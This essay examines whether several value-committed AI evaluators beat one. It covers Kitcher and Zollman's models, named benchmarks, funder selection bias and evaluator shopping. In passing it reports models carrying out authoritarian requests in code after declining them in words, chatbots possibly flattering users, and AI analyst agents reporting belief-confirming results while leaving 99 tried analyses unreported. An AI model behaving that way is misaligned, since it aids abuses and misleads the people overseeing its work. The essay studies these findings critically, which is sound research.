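Several groups can be better than one even when none of them makes a mistake, because they can try different methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists on a morning in 1787, when the evidence gives a score of 0.51 to the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and 0.49 to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the scores, and every chemist changes sides. Although each chemist followed the evidence, the community was foolish, because at any given time nobody was working on a theory that was almost as likely to be right as the favoured one.

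Kitcher turns this into a model about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they agree that crystallography is more promising. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If there are N chemists and at most one method can work, the best number to put on the first method is

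n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3, and k is 0.1. If all 20 use the better method, they have a 52% chance of success. If 13 use it and seven use the worse one, which is the split the formula gives, they have a 59% chance. The split does better because seven people add more to a method that has nobody than to one that already has 13.

Someone has to choose to work on the less promising method. Kitcher thinks we may owe a good deal to stubborn people, such as the few geologists who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have proved it impossible. This may be the best argument for labs with strong commitments. A lab that believes moral advice needs the judgement of experienced people might go on using human graders after everyone else had switched to cheaper AI judges, and it could then notice if the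 AI judges were wrong.

However, Kitcher assumes that the chemists all want the same thing and will recognise the right answer when they see it. His general description of the problem allows for different goals, but he then sets them aside to keep the model simple. Chemists can check the structure of a molecule, but evaluators with different values may never agree that they have found out whether an AI model is safe. The details of models like Kitcher's are also not very secure. In a project description also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens, the models behaved quite differently.

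### How long should labs disagree?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether researchers sometimes agree too quickly. In his model, several doctors know that an old drug helps half of their patients, but they don't know whether a new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief in the new drug. In every round, she gives all her patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then revises her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it, so if they all go back to the old one, they stop learning about the new one.

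Zollman compared a group in which every doctor hears from all the others with a ring in which each hears from only two neighbours. The fully connected group reached agreement faster, but the ring was more likely to settle on the better drug. When all the doctors see the same misleadingly poor results, they may all give up on a good drug at once. In the ring, a few doctors don't see those results and keep testing the drug.

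In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that strong initial beliefs could protect the group in much the same way. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree, even after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs diversity that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then goes away.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with different numbers and found that the less connected ring did better only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two drugs were nearly equal. Otherwise, limiting communication just slowed everyone down. In Zollman's original version, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. If a doctor treats 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves her success rate by about 1.6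 percentage points, 16 times the gap she is trying to detect.

Some AI evaluation looks like this difficult case. Few groups can test for help with biological weapons, and their studies are often small. But researchers don't need a period of diversity to see that GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) used another kind of model and similarly found that diversity helped only if the problems were hard enough.

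Zollman's historical example, stomach ulcers, is also in doubt. Doctors blamed ulcers on acid for decades before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria were the main cause. In the usual account, Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in a 1954 study of 1,180 people, and everyone who read it dropped the bacterial theory. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the ten years before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the theory. The wide circulation of his result therefore can't have been the main reason they abandoned it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann suspect that good historical examples of too much communication are rare. The ulcer case still shows how much can be lost when almost nobody works on the right idea, whatever the reason.

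*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a more optimistic general case. It argues that many things known to help groups, from individual inertia to noisy communication, work by preserving different solutions for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) agrees that researchers who all run the same tests may miss what other tests would show, but warns that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

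That warning applies especially to value-committed labs. Zollman's doctors disagree about a fact, so enough evidence will lead them to agree, but no experiment will get a Catholic and a utilitarian to agree about what makes advice good. Their disagreement does no harm as long as it only leads them to ask different questions. The diversity has lasted too long if one of them keeps using a broken test because supporters like its results.

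Zollman's doctors sometimes benefit from hearing less, which is also in tension with Longino's view that researchers should criticise each other. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, offers a way to reconcile the two in *Is Water H2O?* (2012). He separates the benefits of tolerating several approaches from the benefits of interaction between them. Toleration keeps alternatives available in case the favourite approach fails, and lets different approaches serve different aims. Interaction lets researchers borrow from each other, compete and combine their results. Chang's example of combination is satellite navigation, which uses Newton's physics to place the satellites, and quantum mechanics and relativity to keep their clocks accurate.

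For evaluators, the fall in misses from 30% to 2.7% is mostly a benefit of toleration, because the three labs can achieve it without talking to each other, as long as somebody reads all three reports. But they have to interact to find out which of their warnings are false.

### The case for one public evaluator

A government could instead fund a single evaluator with a large staff and the legal power to test any model. Kitcher's own formula supports this when skilled people are scarce. With six chemists instead of 20, and the other numbers unchanged, the best result under the formula comes from putting all six on the better method. In another version of his model, a method produces little until enough people are working on it, so splitting up the workforce is a mistake if one method needs everyone to produce its full benefit.

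Larger trials also have more statistical power. A trial with 120 participants has a standard error about 42% smaller than a trial with 40, so it can detect effects that three small trials would each miss. Three labs could pool their data if they all used the same design, but pluralists want them to use different ones. Rosenstock and colleagues' results also suggest that labs with larger batches of data would need much less of the kind of diversity that Zollman recommended.

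A company may let one trusted evaluator examine an unreleased model, but it has good reasons to refuse a dozen. Each additional lab is another place from which the model, or a set of dangerous biology questions, could leak. A public evaluator with a legal right of access would also have less reason than METR has now to fear offending the company.

But a public evaluator has values too, and a government may have commercial or political reasons for wanting a particular answer, as the American tests of DeepSeek's models suggest. If a public evaluator were the only one, no other evaluator could catch what it missed.

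Suppose the public evaluator's extra resources let it miss only 10% of dangerous models, while each small lab misses 30%. It would do much better than three small labs with the 20% blind spot, but much worse than three whose errors were independent. The small labs would do better only if their shared blind spot covered less than about 9% of dangerous models, and nobody knows how large the shared blind spots of real evaluators are. The two arrangements can also be combined. One outside lab that missed half of all dangerous models would cut the public evaluator's misses from 10% to 5%, if its errors were independent of the public evaluator's and the company gave it access.

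## What do evaluators with declared values do in practice?

Several evaluators already test AI models against values they state openly. They include a company that serves churches, researchers with a grant from a free-speech charity, a political economist who worries about dictatorship, and a foundation committed mainly to pluralism.

### Advice by a Christian standard

In April 2026, researchers at Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches, published a Christian version of the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It grades models' answers on seven dimensions of a good life, including health, money and faith. The paper, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, names no funder, but it lists contributors from two Christian organisations, the WinShape Foundation and Biblica. Gloo may also have a commercial interest, since churches that think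 general-purpose models serve them badly might look for another supplier.

The researchers start their definition of "Christian" from the Nicene Creed, a statement of faith that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. They leave out political controversies and subjects on which Christians disagree, such as the theology of the sacraments. This makes the test acceptable to more Christians, but it also means the test misses some of the questions on which Christian and secular advisers would differ most.

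About 43% of the 807 questions have a correct answer. The rest, such as how to forgive a friend, call for judgement. For these, a language model plays a Christian expert in each dimension and grades the moral framing of the answer. It also gives credit if the answer brings in other parts of life, as when budget advice mentions generosity.

The researchers combine the scores with a geometric mean, which a weak score lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. A model that scores 90 in one dimension and 40 in another has an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of √(90 × 40) = 60. A model that scores 60 in both dimensions also gets 60, so strength in one dimension can still partly make up for weakness in another, although the researchers say it can't.

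In December 2025, they graded 20 models by a general rubric and by the Christian one. The average overall score fell from 78 to 61, and the averages for each dimension were:

| Dimension | Points lost | Christian rubric | General rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
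| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |

The ranking changed too. Two versions of xAI's Grok tied for first under the general rubric with 85 but scored 63 under the Christian one. Qwen3, a Chinese model, came first there with 70.

A typical answer to the question about forgiveness said that forgiving can help the user heal, and suggested keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. The Christian judges gave it a low score because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping and didn't mention Scripture or reconciliation. They gave a higher score to an answer that cited the Letter to the Ephesians and suggested prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

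The researchers conclude that models default to "Procedural Secularism", which favours personal autonomy and therapeutic language over religious commitments. The sample answers fit this description, but the 17-point drop is weak evidence for it. Models will probably score lower on any rubric with specific requirements than on one that accepts many outlooks. If scores also fell by 17 points under a Buddhist rubric and under a secular humanist one, the drop would be little evidence of secularism. The researchers regard neutrality as itself an evaluative stance and invite other traditions to build parallel benchmarks, which would be a good way to test whether the drop reflects secularism.

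The researchers also go too far when they say the scores reflect a reduced "ability" to reason coherently in Christian terms, because nobody asked the models to reason that way. They acknowledge that models can write in a confessional way on request, and that their study didn't test whether telling the models to answer as Christians would raise the scores.

An atheist could accept that models rarely connect a person's purpose to God unless asked to, and be glad of it. But she would have trouble checking the scores, because the full set of questions and the models' answers aren't public. The researchers repeated part of the grading with a second judge and got similar rankings, but the two judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, which may well make the same mistakes.

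### Chatbots against citizens' meetings

When a chatbot changes someone's mind about a tax, people who disagree about the tax will probably also disagree about whether the chatbot informed or manipulated her. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid this problem by judging the process rather than the resulting opinion. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens give their views before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing proposals in small groups and questioning experts. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, the researchers count that as evidence that its influence is benign.

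Part of their funding was a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute, which promotes truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralisation in AI, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech. FIRE (2025) announced the $1 million programme as a way to build freedom into AI "rather than censorship or control". The Future of Life Foundation and the Institute for Humane Studies also supported the work.

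The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and asked them to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10. Each participant then talked to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the policies, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again. The researchers compared the average shift in ratings on each of 65 proposals with the shift in four deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023.

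People who discussed the policies tended to move in the same direction as the poll participants had. If there were no real link, one this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the questions on American policy and about 1% of the time for those on how chatbots should behave. The travel group showed no significant link, so Hewitt and colleagues attribute the shifts to the discussion of the policies. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. The travel group was a third the size, so a link of the same strength would have been harder to detect.

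On American policy, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings by 0.31 points, but the gap barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The researchers suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, though they didn't test this.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt report no significant overall differences between the six models and call the similarity encouraging. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

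Experts choose the briefings for deliberative polls, and someone who distrusts the polls because she thinks those briefings lean left could accept every figure and draw the opposite conclusion, that the chatbots lean left too. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can choose briefings without a point of view, and that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a chatbot could push people in the right direction with bad arguments.

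The results only partly favor the funders' positions. Cosmos warns that AI may gradually take over people's deliberation, and a reassuring result makes that warning less urgent. But the same result helps a free-speech group that would prefer companies and governments not to restrict what chatbots say.

### Helping a dictator

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tests whether models help people gain undue power over others. His Free Systems lab is based at the Hoover Institution and Stanford's business school, and Hoover says the lab studies how to preserve human liberty. Hoover also says on a fundraising page that donors provide all of its money and that it promotes liberty and free markets. Hall doesn't name a funder for this test, but he thanks a group of people at Anthropic for their comments, and Anthropic makes one of the models he tested.

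He wrote 138 scenarios that drew on the methods of past authoritarians, such as mass surveillance, planted disinformation and the persecution of critics. The requests come at six levels of difficulty. At the first, the user asks openly. At harder levels, the user may use euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or put it in a document. At the last, the user asks for an innocent-looking change to a program whose code plainly serves an authoritarian purpose. Language models grade the replies from 1 to 5, and no model grades its own replies. A score of 4 or 5 counts as resistance.

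In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the last level, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning what the database was for.

Hall concludes that models "cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to", but his results show only that they usually didn't object. Opus 4.6 raised a serious concern about one program and refused to improve another that identified dissidents, so it can sometimes tell what a program is for. A better test of this ability would be to show a model the code and ask what the code is for.

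"Authoritarian" also carries a value judgement. One scenario asks a model to tilt its answers towards a pharmaceutical company's interests, which many people would call dishonest without thinking of dictatorship. Hall fairly presents the case against his own test. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could come from a repressive regime or an ordinary council, and some people think private companies shouldn't decide what an elected government may ask for. Someone with that view could accept Hall's counts but reverse his ranking, putting DeepSeek first for being the most obedient to government. They could also agree with him that a model shouldn't refuse a request in plain words and then carry it out in code.

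Hall's account mentions no legitimate government requests alongside the 138 scenarios, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentator's blog post, cites Claude Fable 5's refusal of 91% of requests in a later version of the test as proof that the model is too cautious to be useful. But those were requests to help an authoritarian regime, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary work.

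The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, comes closer to supplying the missing half. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether models would write political criticism, such as flyers and poems, and treated refusals as a threat to free expression. Models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. A model that refused every request would rank first on Hall's test and last on the Board's, while one that helped critics and refused to help censors would do well on both.

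According to Free Systems, Anthropic now uses Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier results. Few academics have this kind of influence, but training on the test makes later scores harder to interpret. Hall had put his scenarios online, and a model trained on them may resist those 138 requests without resisting new ones. He now wants more scenarios and wants to keep them secret.

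He told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that his lab releases new research every week because AI companies change their products too quickly for academic schedules. He published the first results before checking the AI judges against human ones, and said he would do that check before submitting an academic paper.

### Pluralism as a commitment

The Aithos Foundation's *Mission* says that "there is no universal set of human values" and that the foundation exists to defend diversity of belief. It promises to move AI evaluation from private labs into public view, but does not name a funder.

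The declaration is almost certainly true if it means that no set of values has everyone's agreement. But it could also mean that no values are right for everyone. A devout Christian and a defender of universal human rights would both reject that, and disagreement wouldn't prove them wrong. The Aithos Foundation's *Research* goes further and says the foundation's work demonstrates that a single value system for AI is "both impossible and undesirable". Evidence about what people believe could bear on whether such a system is possible, but showing that it is undesirable also requires a moral argument.

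Aithos wants to test how consistently a model reasons about values, which it calls moral competence, and how the model acts when unsure of the facts or the values. Its research page lists these aims but no results. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a similar approach, which other researchers' work suggests might be needed because a model can produce acceptable answers by imitating moral reasoning, without any stable commitments. The paper proposes to measure moral competence by structural conditions instead of comparing the model with human experts.

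People with different values could use a consistency test. A Catholic and a utilitarian would both want to know if a model condemned a lie in one wording and excused the same lie in another. But a model can be consistently cruel, so a good score wouldn't reassure either much. Aithos also wants models to adapt to context, and somebody has to decide which changes in context should change the answer. A Kantian might object if a model approved of lying to spare a friend's feelings, while the utilitarian might see it as a sensible response to the circumstances.

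### "One set of defaults with another"

In a question-and-answer post from the Cosmos Institute, a reader asked its founder, Brendan McCord, how he could defend truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralisation "without just replacing one set of defaults with another". The reader said that not everyone shares these values, and that China's AI strategy is also explicit and philosophical but starts from different premises.

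McCord agreed that his values are substantive, but argued that they are also conditions for having a moral life at all. In his view, a Confucian, Christian or Marxist morality legitimately binds a person only if she can genuinely endorse it, which requires autonomy. Any worthwhile outlook must also stay open to evidence that it is wrong, which requires truth-seeking. He argued that power over AI should be spread out because no committee is wise enough to decide what is good for everybody. He thought China's approach was brittle because it suppresses the means of discovering its own mistakes, though he called this "a bet, not a proof".

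The argument for truth-seeking is the strongest of the three, because even a dictator needs to know whether his policies are working. The argument for autonomy proves less than McCord needs, because a condition of something valuable doesn't have to outrank everything else. People have to be alive to hold moral commitments, yet some give up their lives for them. A nun who has freely vowed obedience might want an AI model to help her keep the vow, not to keep inviting her to reconsider. McCord is right that freely choosing to submit is different from never having had the choice, but that doesn't settle how much autonomy a developer should have the model protect after she has chosen.

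Declaring values doesn't make evaluators neutral, as the reader said, but it is still an improvement. People can argue with a stated default much more easily than with a hidden one, and they can often use work whose values they reject. Hewitt and colleagues published their code and data, so a Confucian critic could judge the same chatbot conversations by her own standard. The reader's objection has more force against Cosmos as a funder. A benchmark that put social harmony above individual choice would probably struggle to win one of its grants, and if the study never took place, there would be no results to compare. McCord's own distrust of committees gives him a reason to worry about this.

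### How open are the catastrophe evaluators?

Evaluators who worry about catastrophe often define the harm they fear very precisely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports tests the company mostly ran itself, gives an old and a new version of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model met the old threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

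Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier verdicts would have been the same. But a model that halved an expert team's working time might give significant help without replacing a specialist, so choosing between the two wordings involves a judgement about which risks are tolerable. Anthropic deserves credit for printing them side by side, where readers can see what changed. It does not say in either wording how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, and METR also left this out of its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol.

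These evaluators may see little need to declare their values because almost everyone opposes mass death. But people who all want to prevent a pandemic can still disagree about how much useful biology to give up for a small reduction in the risk. Readers of a technical threshold may not notice that anyone made a choice, while readers of Gloo's benchmark can tell from its title that other people might have scored the answers differently.

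But the groups that openly declare their values aren't much better at declaring their trade-offs. Hall doesn't say how many legitimate requests he would let a model refuse to stop one dictator. Gloo's rubric doesn't specify how much a non-Christian user should have to put up with so that a Christian gets better advice.

### Have they checked one another?

None of the four groups appears to have tested another's claims. The case for pluralism depends on such tests, and Longino's conditions require people to answer criticism as well as hold different views.

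Two of the four are also connected. The Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* lists Hall as a Senior Research Fellow, and Cosmos helped fund DeliberationBench. The other fellows include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Hall also advises the crypto research team at the investment firm a16z, and spent eight years advising Meta, whose Llama 4 Scout was one of the models in DeliberationBench. Colleagues can criticise each other, but people who share a liberal outlook are less likely to ask whether democratic deliberation is the right standard.

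The closest thing to a check on Hall's work by other researchers is *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026). It also tests models for authoritarian tendencies, partly with questions from 15 questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people. *AuAu* is a separate measure and does not test whether Hall's results hold up. Running both on the same models could still be informative, because a model might reject authoritarian statements in a questionnaire and then repair the social-credit database.

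Some direct checks would take little effort. Hall put his prompts and the models' replies online, so someone who thinks companies shouldn't overrule elected governments could mark the scenarios she considers legitimate and recalculate the scores without them. Gloo's central worry is that chatbots gradually change users' moral outlook, but its researchers graded only the models' answers. Hewitt and colleagues' method, which measures people's views before and after a conversation, could help test for such changes. Someone could ask Christian volunteers about forgiveness or the purpose of their lives, let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. Ten minutes of conversation couldn't settle a claim about years of use, but a repeated version of the experiment might.

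## How can a plural system of evaluators go wrong?

If Gloo, Hall and the others did start checking one another's work, the arrangement could still fail. A lab's commitments might bias its results. Funders might keep funding only the labs whose methods suit them, and developers might hire whichever evaluator is easiest to please. People might listen only to labs on their own side. Even declarations of values, which are meant to help people judge a result, might lead them to trust it too much.

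### Do researchers find what they hope to find?

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test the same claim, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

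The 71 teams that produced numbers submitted 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew two conclusions, which made 89 in all. Teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand what they thought of immigration. Neither these attitudes nor the researchers' expertise was significantly associated with the results. Researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained even after the organisers catalogued more than a hundred of the teams' decisions. If this is right, two labs with opposite politics may often disagree for reasons unrelated to politics, and an audience that knows their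 politics will wrongly blame politics for the disagreement.

Engzell (2023) argued in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the spread was less alarming than it looked. The teams could choose between two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so they were testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was between different models from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for it, rather than find the best possible test. Evaluators who set out to learn whether a model is "biased" are in much the same situation.

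Breznau later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas and came to a different view. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they sorted the teams by their members' opinions into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 that were moderate. The average estimates were 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams and −0.008 for the moderates. The gap between the two opposed groups was only 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and disciplines. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

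Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. One of these choices was whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as net migration. Borjas and Breznau argue that the first study missed the effect of ideology because it held such choices constant, even though ideology affected the results through them. Similarly, comparing drug trials while holding the dose constant would miss any advantage a company had gained by choosing the dose.

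Other researchers soon disputed the new result. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the effect to what they call a coding error, which excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the ideological pattern. When they restored those teams, the effect was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, adds that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline, and that the original paper doesn't explain why differences in discipline should have hidden it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing needs correcting.

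Both sides checked their conclusions by running many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect (at the 10% level) in 88.2% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant effect in only three, which were the original authors' preferred version and two close variants of it. Each side chose which versions to include, so readers can't settle the disagreement by comparing these counts.

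It isn't even obvious what a biased researcher would have wanted to find. A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. Borjas and Breznau call their own evidence exploratory, and nine anti-immigration teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. The evidence from human researchers so far doesn't establish that commitments bias results, but it also gives a lab with value commitments no reason to assume that its own don't.

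The peer scores are encouraging for critics of such labs. Other participants scored each team's methods without seeing its results, and on a standardised scale the moderate teams averaged 0.35, the anti-immigration teams 0.03 and the pro-immigration teams −0.33. If ideology did lead some teams to unusual designs, their peers partly noticed. But those peers may just have preferred conventional designs, which aren't always the best.

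### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

Experimenters can easily assign beliefs to AI agents, whereas they can't assign researchers their politics at random. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the immigration data and three other datasets, which covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight. The agents all ran on the same AI model. Each read a short paragraph stating a belief about the question and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

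On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs reported average effects 0.020 apart, 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams. The agents still disagreed, by 0.008, when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with anyone's attitudes. There was almost no gap in the first round, but it grew as the agents explored and again when they picked a final analysis. In one case, two agents saw nearly the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Either response could be reasonable, but an agent that questions only the results that contradict its view will tend to end up confirming that view.

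Reviewers mostly found nothing wrong. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of three statistically trained people passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers read only a summary of the chosen analysis, so they couldn't see the 99 other analyses that the agent had tried and not reported.

A similar study by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief. They ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets, one of them from METR's trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling it to look for support made a large one. The share of analysts that found support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical analysts and those told most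 strongly to seek confirmation. The two studies may disagree because Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 analyses before choosing one, which gives a belief more chances to affect the result, but neither study tested this explanation.

Bertran and colleagues also used a stricter reviewer, an AI auditor that read the whole record of each run. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by neutral or opinionated analysts, and more than half of those by analysts told to seek confirmation. The analysts' instructions still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed.

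The agents in both studies were only playing believers, so neither study measures how far a human lab would drift. But they show how a result can drift without anyone breaking a rule. A lab that fears AI-assisted bioterrorism might test a model with six harnesses and report the result from the one with which it did the most harm, reasoning sensibly that attackers will also look for the best tools. A lab that thinks such fears are overblown might report a typical result. Each choice is easy to defend, and a critic could judge it fairly only if she also had the results from the other five harnesses.

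### How can funders bias honest labs?

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a way money can bias a field without changing what any researcher thinks. Its main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s expected these drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard was cautious, and his colleagues tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

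Drug companies funded the faster approach. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and his views were the same as before he received it. The funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, until even researchers without industry money used the faster approach. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

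Holman and Bruner then built a version of Zollman's model in which 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment is better, with a success rate of 50% against the drug's 45%, but some researchers use methods that are biased toward the drug. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods are biased enough. Whenever someone leaves the field, the replacement learns a method from one of the remaining researchers, most likely a productive one. The researchers are indifferent to money and follow the evidence they see. Even so, modest funding made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still.

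Simple numbers show how quickly selection can work. Suppose that a model really is hazardous and that 100 labs test it. Fifty are strict, and each has an 80% chance of reporting the hazard. The other 50 are lenient, and each has a 40% chance. A funder renews only the labs that report no hazard. On average, that leaves 10 strict labs and 30 lenient ones, so 75% of the survivors are lenient. New labs fill the vacancies in the same proportions, and the funder does the same again:

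| | Strict labs | Lenient labs | Labs expected to report the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| After one round | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 10% | 90% | 44% |

No lab has falsified anything or changed its methods. An investigator who interviewed every scientist and checked every calculation would find them all honest, because the bias comes from which labs kept their funding. A donor who wants alarming results can create the opposite bias by renewing only the labs that report a hazard. The share of strict labs then rises from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. That is an improvement here because the hazard is real, but she would favour the same labs if it weren't.

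Developers can favor some evaluators over others without paying them. If a developer offers early access only to groups whose methods seldom find problems, those groups will publish first on each new model, and younger researchers will want to work for them.

The example exaggerates the speed, since few funders would drop a lab after one unwelcome report, and no one has shown that this kind of selection has changed the mix of AI evaluators. But the mechanism is awkward for pluralists because it works only when evaluators use different methods. In Holman and Bruner's model, funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had no reason to prefer anyone. A pluralist can answer that uniform methods are safe only if they are good, and that a field made up entirely of lenient labs would already have the problem that develops gradually in the table.

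Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can worsen the distortion caused by industry money unless it comes with restrictions. For example, a public agency that rewards the most productive researchers may reward those who are productive because industry funded them.

### Shopping for a pass

A developer doesn't have to influence the labs, or even wait for them to change. It can ask several and publish the answer it likes best, which is called evaluator shopping. Suppose that each of five independent evaluators wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. The chance that at least one passes it is

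1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

If the developer can keep the other reports private, it can get an honest certificate for an unsafe model two times out of three.

Shopping also makes a genuine pass less informative. Suppose each evaluator passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass from one evaluator, chosen in advance, is then 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. But if a developer can choose from five evaluators, almost every safe model will get a pass and so will 67% of unsafe ones, so a pass is only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. A buyer who doesn't know about the other four evaluators will treat the evidence as three times as strong as it is.

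Several labs with independent errors are very good at catching hazards when all their reports are public, but the same independence helps a developer shop around for a pass. If all five evaluators made identical mistakes, the developer's chance of finding a pass would stay at 20%.

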